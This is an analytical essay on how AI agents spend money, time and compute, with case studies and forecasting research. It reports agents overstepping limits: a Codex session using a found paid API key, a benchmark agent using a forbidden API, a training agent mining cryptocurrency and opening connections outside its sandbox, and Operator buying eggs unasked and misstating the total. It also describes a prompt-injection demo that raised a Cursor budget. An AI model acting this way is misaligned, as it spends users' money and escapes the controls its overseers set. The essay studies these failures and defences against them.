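InfoQ argues that for an agent renting machines in a loop, the difference between alerts on events and alerts on spending "is the entire bill". This is nearly true at $272 an hour if the response is automatic. At $50,000 an hour, even five minutes costs thousands of dollars, so it's better to prevent the spending than to detect it.

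The cloud consultant Tobias Schmidt, whose analysis InfoQ quotes, recommends service control policies, which are rules that an organisation sets for its accounts and that can forbid expensive types of machine. InfoQ suggests giving each agent its own account, so that the rule doesn't restrict anyone else. If the DN42 agent could have rented only servers costing $5 a month, even 100 of them would have cost about $17 for the day. Such a rule doesn't limit the number of machines, though, or the charges for traffic or Lambda functions. The same kind of policy can forbid AI models that the agent doesn't need, but it can't stop the agent from calling a permitted model too often.

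Prepaid credit can limit every kind of charge, as long as the provider deducts charges promptly and stops service at zero. If the provider's figures are a day old, the agent can spend several times the balance before the provider notices. A provider could avoid this by setting aside the price of the next hour before starting a machine. Credit that only reduces a later bill does not limit spending, because the service continues at the normal price after the credit runs out. Stopping service at zero may interrupt useful work, which is a reason to keep only the agent's money in the account.

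After stopping the agent, the DN42 operator promised to replace it with a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a 100 Mbps scanning limit. The key could help a lot if it restricted which machines the agent could start. The scanning limit alone would keep traffic charges below about $100 a day at 9 cents per gigabyte, but it wouldn't prevent charges for idle machines. InfoQ reports that the operator also concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have avoided the duplicates, but a limit on machine types would have contained the cost of either agent. DN42 responded by banning the agent and allowing only real people to take part.

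Sometimes the spender can also change the limit, as with the Codex timeout. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer at the security company OX Security used up its monthly budget for Cursor, an AI coding tool, within hours. After Cursor notified him that he had exceeded the limit, he found that he could raise the whole organisation's limit to more than $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator. Cursor didn't tell the administrator. OX Security also built a demonstration attack in which a malicious link put instructions into a user's Cursor chat, raised the limit and started an endless series of requests. An agent working under the same login could have used the same setting, although neither case shows an agent raising its own budget, since the first involved a human developer and the second a deliberate attack.

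## Agents that drew on resources they had not been given

An agent that runs out of a resource can stop, ask for more, or substitute another resource that it can reach but that nobody allotted to the task, such as a paid key left in a settings file. Unlike the developer who raised his company's Cursor limit, an agent that substitutes leaves the limit unchanged and continues spending where it doesn't apply. Even a hard limit on one resource therefore won't contain an agent's spending unless the other resources within its reach are also controlled.

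### The $453 Codex session

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case from July 2026. A user split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, which ran on a ChatGPT subscription with an allowance of Codex use. The user told each session to keep working until its batch was complete and prohibited some things, such as using the ChatGPT website, but didn't mention OpenAI's metered API. The user hadn't planned to use the API and so hadn't thought to forbid it.

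One session reached the subscription's usage limit. According to the user, it then wrote four programs that sent the work to the paid API, and a fifth to check the results. The programs took their key from a .env file, a text file where the user's application kept its settings, including kels for OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The user first wrote that this file was in the session's working folder, but later corrected this, saying it was at the top of the project, a few levels above.

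The session worked quite carefully. It checked that it could find OpenAI's server. While it waited for the results of six trial items, it wrote the program for the video part of the job, which would not start until all 1,367 results from another part existed. The first draft of the programs already had an option for switching from OpenAI to Gemini.

OpenAI's billing record for 19 July lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. That is roughly 24 cents and 32,000 tokens per request. Google's charges rose over the same hours, but the user's application used the same Gemini key, so the user couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the agent.

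The user had set a $600 monthly spending limit on the OpenAI account, with alerts at 80% and 100%. The July bill was $812.47; without that one day, it would have been about $359. The limit did not stop the spending, and the user couldn't see how OpenAI implements it.

Codex's request log showed nothing unusual, because Codex had only run some scripts and the Python programs had called the API. The user found the spending on the billing dashboard.

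This is one user's account, though the user kept a transcript, a billing export and invoices. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company charges for such calls if a local script reads a key and makes them, but they didn't confirm that this happened here. An OpenAI employee later wrote that the company was reviewing the case, then closed the thread without reporting a finding.

### Had the session run out?

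The user's line numbers don't fit the order of events in the post. In the transcript, which is about 4,440 lines long, the first program's code is in the opening lines, the check on OpenAI's server is at line 1,096, and the usage-limit notice is at the end. Yet the user writes in a reply that the session wrote the programs directly after the notice.

The subscription was paying for the session's calls to the model, so a session with no allowance left couldn't have written a program, or started on the next one while it waited for results. This session therefore probably began using the paid API while it still had some allowance left, and ran out later. However, the saved transcript begins partway through the first program, so an earlier notice could be missing. The user may also have resumed the session without mentioning it.

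If the session had already used up its subscription allowance, it used the paid API as a substitute. If it hadn't, it may have been following the usual way to analyse thousands of files, which is to write a script that sends each one to an API. A programmer might well write the same script, but would probably ask whose key to use. The session spent money the user hadn't allotted in either case, but it was responding to a limit only in the first. A log with timestamps would show whether the allowance ran out before the session turned to the API.

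### How the forum explained it

The user called the session's behavior "competent pursuit of the goal". This fits the transcript, since the programs did the assigned work and the session planned ahead, but it doesn't explain why the session spent the money. The limit notice gave two options, buying more credits or trying again on 25 July. The instruction to continue until the batch was complete didn't cover whether avoiding a six-day wait was worth $453, and a competent employee would have seen that this was the user's decision.

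One commenter had often seen Codex try a different path when blocked, such as connecting to GitHub through another protocol. This habit is normally useful, but the commenter suspected it had led to the bill. The user agreed, but pointed out that none of the GitHub alternatives costs money. Another forum member's model replaced Google Maps imagery with a provincial dataset, without being told to, because Google doesn't allow machine learning on its images. That agent worked around an obstacle to respect a restriction, so the habit isn't in itself a disregard for rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says more generally that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

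A third commenter thought the session had treated access to a paid API key as permission to spend money on it. This is the assumed permission explanation, and the user considered it a better summary than anything in the original post. The user doesn't report that the session broke any of its prohibitions, which gives some support to the idea that it took silence about the API as consent. But in the published excerpts the session never reasons about whether it was allowed to use the key, and it may not have considered the question.

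These readings are compatible. A session pursuing a goal and used to working around obstacles will probably try the key, and if it treats access as permission, it has no reason to ask first. None of the readings shows whether the session gave any weight to the user's money. One could test this by offering a session a paid key and a slightly less convenient free route. A session that assumes permission but gives weight to cost would take the free route.

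The user has now instructed the agent not to use metered APIs, and to record its progress and stop when it reaches a limit. These instructions might well have prevented the bill, but that wouldn't show which explanation was right, because an agent that gives no weight to money may still obey a direct prohibition.

### Is Codex different from other products?

The user had expected Codex to stop because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had either asked before spending money or found a free alternative "without a single exception". This comparison is anecdotal, since the user doesn't say how many times this had happened, and the two agents' jobs were presumably different.

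Other evidence makes the contrast look less clear. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. (Authentication tokens are credentials, not the tokens that providers bill for.) Anthropic's *Manage API key environment variables in Claude Code* also warns that Claude Code can run up surprise charges for users who have both a subscription and a stored API key, although the program notifies them of the conflict.

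Anthropic says Claude Code presents options for continuing on paid credits when the subscription runs out, and the forum user reports that Codex also stopped and offered a choice between waiting and paying. The $453 was spent through scripts that never reached this prompt. A fair comparison of the two products would have to give both the same job, the same instructions and access to the same key.

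A similar bill can arise without any decision by an agent. In *Unexpected API charges from Codex CLI despite ChatGPT login*, another forum user had logged in with a ChatGPT subscription, but the Codex program picked up an API key from each project's .env file and spent about $10, apparently because of how it chose between the two payment methods. That can't explain the $453, because Codex's own requests that day went to the subscription.

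### A key supplied for scoring

An agent tested in *PostTrainBench* used a key for a purpose its instructions had ruled out. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can train other models. Each agent received a small language model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and up to ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU).

Some of the benchmarks use an OpenAI model to judge the answers, so the agents needed an OpenAI API key to score their work. They could also use it to generate training data. To prevent this, Rank and colleagues added a line to the scoring script forbidding any use of the API except scoring. They report that the line made violations much less common but didn't eliminate them.

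The one violation found was by GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which used an API to generate data after noting that this wasn't allowed. The agent noted the restriction about two and a half hours into the run and switched to public datasets. For several hours its training attempts failed, and the model it was training produced garbled text. Around the seventh hour, the agent considered using the API to create 200 to 500 examples of creative writing, then ran a script that called GPT-4o mini. It didn't mention the restriction again.

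Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context during the long session. This is plausible because the model's runs averaged about 960,000 tokens and its context holds 400,000. A request to keep costs down may be lost in a similar way when the context is summarized. Alternatively, the agent may still have had the restriction but given it less weight after hours of failure. Repeating the restriction in every prompt would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should keep the restriction in context but might do little to stop an agent that had become willing to break it.

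The paper's abstract describes agents "using API keys they find", which suggests that they searched for credentials. The body describes a single violation of the restriction, involving a key that the researchers had supplied. A few hundred short texts from a small model cost very little, so the case matters because the agent broke a rule, not because of the money it spent. It is also a good example of substitution, although the agent turned to the API after failing to produce a working model with the permitted datasets, not after exhausting a budget.

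### Mining during the training of ROME

The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model from a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba. The team generated large numbers of practice runs in which an agent used tools and executed code inside sandboxes. During this work, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by doing large amounts of calculation.

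The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and when they compared the times with their own logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the traffic. In one instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and someone outside could have used that connection to reach the machine. The agent also diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency.

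These behaviors were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviors as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden security pitfalls and examples of an agent handling them safely.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the episode to "convergent instrumental goals", the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot. An agent that mines currency is acquiring money, but money is useful to an agent only if it can spend it on its goal. *Let It Flow* doesn't describe a purchase or a plan for one, or explain how currency would have helped with a coding task. Mining also takes computing power away from other work. If the training reward depended only on the task, mining would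 not have increased the agent's reward.

It is unclear which model did the mining. The report describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, some of which came from other models such as Claude and Qwen3-Coder, but the wording suggests that ROME itself was being trained by reinforcement learning at the time. The report includes no logs of the incident and doesn't give the number of GPUs or the cost.

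This was diversion rather than substitution, because no resource had run out. If the account is accurate, the incident was a serious security failure, because the agent acted outside its sandbox and the firewall flagged it before anything in the training system did. The incident is weak evidence about why agents consume resources until the team publishes what the agent wrote before it started mining.

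### A dozen eggs for $31.43

A much smaller case involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, and he didn't realize that providing them also gave it use of the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved to Instacart, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a purchase.

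The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, service and bag fees added $12.24, and a tip and a priority fee another $6, for a total of $31.43. Operator declined a paid membership. It then told Fowler that the total was $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

Operator misjudged the cost and treated a request to find eggs as approval to buy them. OpenAI's rules required it to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that it had fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

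OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* also says that the agent hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. That couldn't have helped Fowler, because the card worked and the shop accepted the order, so Operator didn't get stuck. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, ChatGPT's later agent mode asks for permission before making a purchase.

### When access looks like permission

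In all of these cases, somebody had made the resource available for one purpose and the agent used it for another:

| Case | What the agent used | Why it was within reach | Rule about this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex session | Paid API keys | The user's application needed them | None |
| PostTrainBench run | OpenAI API key | The agent needed it for scoring | Forbidden |
| ROME training | GPUs | The team provided them for training | None reported |
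| Operator | Saved credit card | It came with the shopping login | Ask before buying |

Assumed permission explains the Codex session best, because the agent had to fill a gap in its instructions. It explains the PostTrainBench violation only if the agent had lost track of the rule, since it had earlier acknowledged that it lacked permission. Operator's rule came from OpenAI, not Fowler, and the agent may have failed to apply it because it misread what he wanted. For ROME, it's hard to see why the agent would have thought it was allowed to mine cryptocurrency.

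The Codex instructions had a common gap. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so a coding agent has to infer them from context. The paper introduces a test of how often agents take unauthorised steps while doing harmless tasks. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports results from about 7,500 runs of such a test on four products. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state what the agent was authorised to do, and in 0.0% when the prompt did.

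The survey suggests that the agent was reacting to the sentence about scope, not inferring the limits from the task. Stating the limits made a large difference, which fits assumed permission. But the test covers unrequested actions in general, so the rate for spending money could be higher or lower. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. This is another reason to doubt the forum user's contrast between Codex and Claude Code.

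A sentence in the prompt covers only what the user thinks to mention. The other approach is to block the agent from using anything it has not been permitted to use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent can use and deciding whether a particular call is allowed, given its amount and destination. The paper is about attackers who trick an agent into misusing its tools, but the distinction applies equally to agents that nobody has tricked. The Codex session passed the first check because it could read the file, and nothing checked whether its calls were allowed.

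Programs that run on a user's own computer often inherit all the access of the program that started them, without separate authorisation for each credential. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls this "ambient authority". The Python programs could read the keys because they inherited the session's access, which came from the user.

The PostTrainBench researchers could keep the key on a separate server that accepts a trained model and returns its score. The agent could not then misuse the key, even if it forgot the rule. The Codex user could have moved the keys out of the project or given each one a small budget, though a budget would have helped only if it were a hard limit.

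### What substitution adds to the evidence

Substitution is stronger evidence than a loop that an agent is using resources to pursue a goal. An agent in a loop, like the accounting agent that Mandiant described, may be repeating itself without getting closer to the goal, while an agent that substitutes has to do something different to get the same result.

The Codex session found a key, wrote programs that used it, checked the connection, put the parts of the job in order and wrote a final audit. These steps have little in common except that they all helped complete the batch. A confused agent might take one of them by accident, but if it had an independent one in five chance of taking each, it would take all five in only one run out of 3,125. The steps aren't independent, since a model that starts to write such a program tends to add the usual parts, but the goal still explains them much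 more easily than a series of errors would.

The PostTrainBench violation supports the same conclusion. The agent tried public data first and turned to the API when that failed. Neither case shows how common such behavior is, because people rarely write forum posts about sessions that stopped when they should have.

An agent can pursue a goal without maximising, however. Armstrong's AI that wants exactly 15 widgets would also find a new supplier if its usual one closed, but it would stop ordering once it had enough parts. Substitution therefore rules out an agent that is merely stuck, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that wants to finish a job from one that would use everything it could get.

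The details of the Codex case look more like an agent finishing a job than one trying to use as much as possible. The user had allotted nothing for the API, so any spending was over budget, but the amount was roughly in proportion to the work. One part had 1,367 items, and the session made 1,917 requests across all the parts it worked on. By default, the first draft of its program sent one request at a time and made at most three attempts. An agent trying to maximize its usage would have had no reason to choose such low settings, although the session may have changed them later.

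PostTrainBench provides better evidence against maximisation, because its agents had a free resource that could still have helped them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving its results when Rank and colleagues raised its time limit to ten hours, yet at its default setting it used only about four of the ten on average. This model, which broke the rule about the key, therefore usually left more than half of its permitted GPU time unused. Some other agents stopped after two or three hours. When the researchers tried a 20-hour limit, agents often finished well before the tenth hour, and the researchers gave up on the longer runs. These agents may have misjudged how much another hour would help, but they weren't using all the free time they had.

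The most useful missing fact about the Codex session is why the spending ended on 19 July. The user stopped the Codex processes and replaced the keys after discovering the charges, but doesn't say whether the batch was already complete. If the programs had finished and the session had made no further requests, it used the API only for as long as the job required. Russell's prediction would fit the case much better if the session was sending finished items back for another analysis when the user stopped it.

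## Whether agents can tell what they are spending

The PostTrainBench agents that stopped with free hours left may have misjudged how much another hour would help, and the DN42 agent may not have known what its five machines cost. Misjudged consumption can explain such behavior only if agents are bad at seeing or forecasting what they use. Researchers have measured this for tokens, time and, less carefully, the space left in a model's context.

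### Four things an agent would need

To estimate what a job will cost, an agent needs a meter that shows what it has used so far, the price of each thing it uses, a clock for anything billed by the hour, and a forecast of the work still to do. Suppose an agent has spent $2, expects 30 more turns at 6 cents each, and will need a $3-an-hour machine for another half hour. It should expect a total of $5.30. If it doesn't know what the machine costs, it will expect $3.80. If the job needs twice as many more turns and twice as much more machine time as it forecast, the bill will be $8.60, even if its meter and prices are accurate.

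An agent's prompt usually doesn't include a running total of the compute, money and time it has used. Prices change after a model's training ends, so the agent has to look them up. The studies below measure tokens, minutes and simulated stock, so they provide little evidence of how well agents know real prices.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) lists what a model can know about time while it writes. It has learned from its training data how long tasks take people, and a program can put the current time in its prompt, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates text. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a provider's API and 20 seconds on a home computer, and nothing in the prompt shows which applies.

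### Asking an agent at every step

An agent's forecast of its spending is the hardest part to test fairly, because making the forecast uses tokens. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues avoid this by separating the forecast from the task. They record an agent working through a task, then replay the recording to the same model, one turn further each time, and ask how much more it will need to finish. The model answers with a range or says it can't finish within the budget. They also give the model a summary of what each turn has used so far, so BAGEN mainly tests the model's forecasts rather than its ability to track past spending.

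The researchers tested five models in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens. Search-R1 consists of questions that take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens. SWE-bench consists of real software issues. In the simulated warehouse, the model has to forecast dollars, weeks and storage together.

If the agent goes on to succeed, and it really needed R more tokens, a range from L to H scores

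1 − (H − L)/R

as long as R lies inside the range and the result isn't negative. Otherwise the score is zero. Take an agent that needs another 1,000 tokens to solve a puzzle:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 500 to 1,500 | 0 (too wide) |
| 600 to 900 | 0 (too low) |
| Impossible | 0 |

The answer "500 to 1,500" is true but receives no credit, because a range as wide as the amount being estimated does little to help someone plan a budget.

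The average scores in the paper are hard to interpret. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Sokoban, Lin and colleagues report an average of 0.313 and a hit rate (the share of ranges that contained the true figure) of 8.8%. This formula alone can't produce that average, because misses score 0 and hits score at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.088. The hit rate is easier to compare. Each cell in this table gives the task success rate, then the hit rate. The warehouse has no success rate because its goal is to make as much money as possible.

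| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse (hits only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% / 30% | 76% / 23% | 56% / 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 22% | 71% / 37% | 52% / 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% / 23% | 54% / 21% | 39% / 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% / 44% | 68% / 21% | 35% / 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33% / 7% | 35% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 17% |

Lin and colleagues put the correlation between task strength and budget awareness at about 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The figure is rough, because one passage describes it as relating success to hit rates and another as relating success to judgments of whether the task was still feasible. The rates in the table give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and hits, but this comes almost entirely from Qwen3, which is the weakest model at the tasks and usually among the worst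 at the forecasts. Without Qwen3, the correlation is about −0.06, so among the four stronger models, skill at the tasks is almost unrelated to skill at forecasting the resources they will take.

Even within forecasting, a model can be good at one task and bad at another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the five models at recognising Sokoban puzzles it was going to fail, but the worst at estimating how many more tokens the other puzzles would take.

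### Too hopeful, and for too long

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, predicted ranges that missed the actual value were more often too low than too high. This optimistic bias was stronger in weaker models, and the misses from Opus and Sonnet were the most evenly split.

The forecasts have some value. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared them with a simple rule that assumes each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. If four turns out of twelve have cost $200,000, the rule predicts another $400,000. The models usually predicted storage better than this rule did, especially early on, but the rule often predicted dollars just as well as the models.

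Recognising failure was harder. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The model may make that late change without understanding that its approach is hopeless. The prompt tells it its limit and how much it has used, so when 2,400 of 2,500 tokens are gone and the boxes are still far from their targets, it can work out by subtraction that it can't finish in time. An agent with no budget in its prompt, like most of those in the incidents, couldn't do that subtraction, and it's unclear whether it would ever warn that it was failing.

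The warning is still somewhat informative. If Lin and colleagues had stopped each run the first time the model said "impossible", they would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### What training improved

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts on Sokoban. Its judgments of whether a run could still succeed were right only 25.5% of the time at first, and about 90% of the time after training on worked examples. Part of this gain probably came from learning how to answer, because half the test cases were feasible and a model that always gave the same valid answer would have scored 50%.

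The ranges improved less. After the model was trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, the share of ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%, and the midpoint was typically off by 28%. Reinforcement learning alone failed completely. The model called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

The 47% often understates what the model learned, because the reward used in training has the same form as the score above. Suppose a model knows only that the true figure is between 500 and 1,500, with every value equally likely. Answering with the whole range gets an average reward of 0.09. The best answer, about 963 to 1,500, gets an average of 0.30 but is right only 54% of the time. A model trained on this reward therefore learns to miss fairly often unless it can narrow the figure down. When the researchers instead trained the model to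 give ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the answer, more than 90% of them were right, but each range was 2,000 tokens wide, which is most of a 2,500-token budget.

The same kind of training did better elsewhere, with coverage reaching 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for costs in the warehouse. But coverage was zero on SWE-bench, the environment most like the work people give to coding agents. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the first. These small models seem to have learned how much a Sokoban puzzle or a warehouse usually consumes, but little about forecasting in general.

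### Forecasting a coding job before it starts

A user would most like to know the price before the agent begins. Bai and colleagues tested whether agents could predict their token use, with the same eight models whose use they had already measured, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and three versions of Claude Sonnet. Each model got the same 500 software issues as before, but was told to estimate how many tokens a fix would take instead of writing one. It could look around the code and run the existing tests before giving its estimate. The prompt included one complete example of a good estimate.

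The best correlation between forecast and real use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so those forecasts accounted for roughly 15% of the variation between tasks (0.39 squared). When the researchers removed the example from the prompt, only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could still follow the instructions, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Every model's estimates were too low, especially for input tokens. The way input builds up may explain this. In the earlier example of an agent that rereads its whole history, a 50-turn run reads 2.95 million tokens. A forecast based on 25 turns would be 850,000 tokens, even if calculated correctly. Underestimating the turns by a factor of two would therefore underestimate the tokens by a factor of about three and a half.

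Re-sent context can't fully explain the low estimates, because Lin and colleagues leave it out of their token counts and their models still guessed too low. Those models seem to have underestimated how much work the tasks themselves would take.

The same agent's runs on the same issue vary in cost, which limits how accurate any such forecast could be. An honest forecast would have to be a range. People don't predict cost much better. Professional developers had rated the issues by how long a fix should take, and 6.7% of those rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average issue rated over an hour.

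Estimating can also use many tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on estimating as on the job. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many, and GPT-5.2 less than 6%, for forecasts only a little worse than the best. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports that a cheap probe can predict what a new coding task will cost without asking the agent.

### Time

For time, the errors go the other way, toward overestimates. Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. The estimates of two small open models had no clear relation to the actual times.

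He also gave the models pairs of tasks and asked which would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of them right. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time. The other three models scored close to 50%, so GPT-5's result may be partly luck, but it is consistent with judging time by how difficult a task sounds.

Newer models do better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 222 tasks to three recent models in their usual software: Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Each model forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit.

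| Model | Median forecast | Median real time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

Within each model, the forecasts rose almost in proportion to the real times, so the models could tell long jobs from short ones and weren't just giving a stock answer, even though the three medians were identical. Sol's main fault was that it consistently overestimated times by a factor of about three, which a user could correct by dividing its forecasts by three.

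An agent that misjudges its own speed can overestimate how long a job will take while underestimating how many tokens it will use. If it forecasts 100,000 tokens in 15 minutes but uses 300,000 in 10, it is using tokens at 4.5 times the rate it expected. Such mistakes would be expected if models can't see their own speed, as Garikaparthi says. But the token and time studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast between their findings may have another cause.

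Agents can judge a run's duration much more easily afterwards than in advance, as long as the record contains the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each model how long a finished run had taken. With the full record, Sol's typical error was 7%. Without timestamps and other clues, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions, and on the longer jobs all three were within a factor of two. So these agents have no sense of time passing, but they can work it out from the timestamps in their logs, which are plentiful in coding work.

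Agents have to check what they are spending, though. In one test, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, then counted from that first check and answered at 15 minutes. An agent that reads a meter only between steps can't use it to notice that a step is running too long.

An agent that can see the time may still not use it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models allow for the time between a user's messages when they decide whether to call a tool again. They often didn't, and either relied on stale information or fetched new information they didn't need. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, timestamps didn't fix this. Showing agents the time did help in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), where pairs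 of agents negotiated a job offer against a deadline of four to six minutes, on a simulated clock that ran at 150 words a minute. Agents that saw the remaining time at every turn often reached far more deals than agents that knew only the total time. When the limit was a number of turns instead, agents closed nearly every deal, which suggests that those given only the total time could bargain but had lost track of the time.

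### Running out of room

A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is also a budget, and some models seem to keep track of it. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that when the model ran in Devin, the company's coding agent, it summarized its progress and hurried to finish as the window filled up. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete when it still had plenty of room. Cognition found that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, while being "very precise about these wrong estimates".

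A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't fix this, so the engineers added another at the end. They got better results by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, where its window used to end, the model now appeared to have 80% of its window left, and it worked normally.

This is one company's account of one model, without figures. It's useful because the model erred toward using fewer tokens, which shows that an agent that misjudges its resources can stop too soon as well as too late. The trick also shows that the model acted on its estimate, right or wrong, since seeing a number that looked like a limit changed how much it did.

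The remaining space in a context window is also hard to estimate. Anthropic now offers developers a feature that clears old tool results as the window fills, so free space can increase as well as decrease.

### Missing figures and bad forecasts

Most agents are not shown their running cost or the prices, which should be easy to fix. An agent can usually find out how much time has passed if it checks. Even with all this information, agents still forecast their spending poorly. BAGEN shows this most clearly because its models could see how much they had used.

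The measured errors in agents' token estimates are too small to explain the largest bills by themselves. An agent that estimates a third of the tokens it needs will use three times its estimate, but an error of that size doesn't explain 15,000 calls in an hour.

Repeating the error makes it far more expensive, because an agent that always expects the next $5 to finish the job never gives up on an impossible one. Bai and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 issues that all eight models failed than on the issues that all of them solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Recognising a hopeless task probably does more to prevent runaway bills than precisely forecasting the cost of an ordinary one.

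Stronger models are better at some parts of this but not others. The forecasts of the Claude Sonnet models improved with each generation, and the weakest models in BAGEN were the most optimistic. Astra's time forecasts were better than Sol's. But GPT-5 overestimated its times by more than GPT-4o did, though it was better at telling long tasks from short ones, and the four stronger models in BAGEN show no link between skill at the work and skill at forecasting it. Of the three newest models, Fable 5.1 made the best time forecasts but was by far the worst at working for as long as it was asked to. It finished within 5% of the requested time in 4% of runs, compared with 63% for Astra.

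The token studies also used older models than *AgentTime*, so the newest models may predict their token use better than these results suggest. Progress in estimating time gives some reason to expect this, but a typical error of nearly a factor of three is still too large to rely on an agent's own estimate.

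## How agents behave when given a budget or a price

An agent may know what it is spending and still not adjust its behavior. Incidents are weak evidence of whether agents adjust, because each happened once, under conditions nobody controlled. In an experiment, researchers can keep the task the same while they raise a limit, put a price on a tool or show the agent its balance, and see whether its spending changes.

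### Raising the limit on web searches

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents 1,266 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The agents could run searches and open pages, and a program stopped them when they used up their allowance of either. The basic agent had no information about the allowance, so it had no reason to save searches.

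| Model | Limit on searches | Average searches made | Questions that reached the limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

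Gemini 2.5 Pro searched only slightly more with a limit of 100 than with a limit of 30. Apart from chance, the higher limit could only affect the 9% of questions on which the agent had reached the lower one, and the increase averages about five extra searches for each of those questions. Flash searched more when the limit rose from 30 to 50, because the lower limit had been ending many of its runs. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 added only one search per question.

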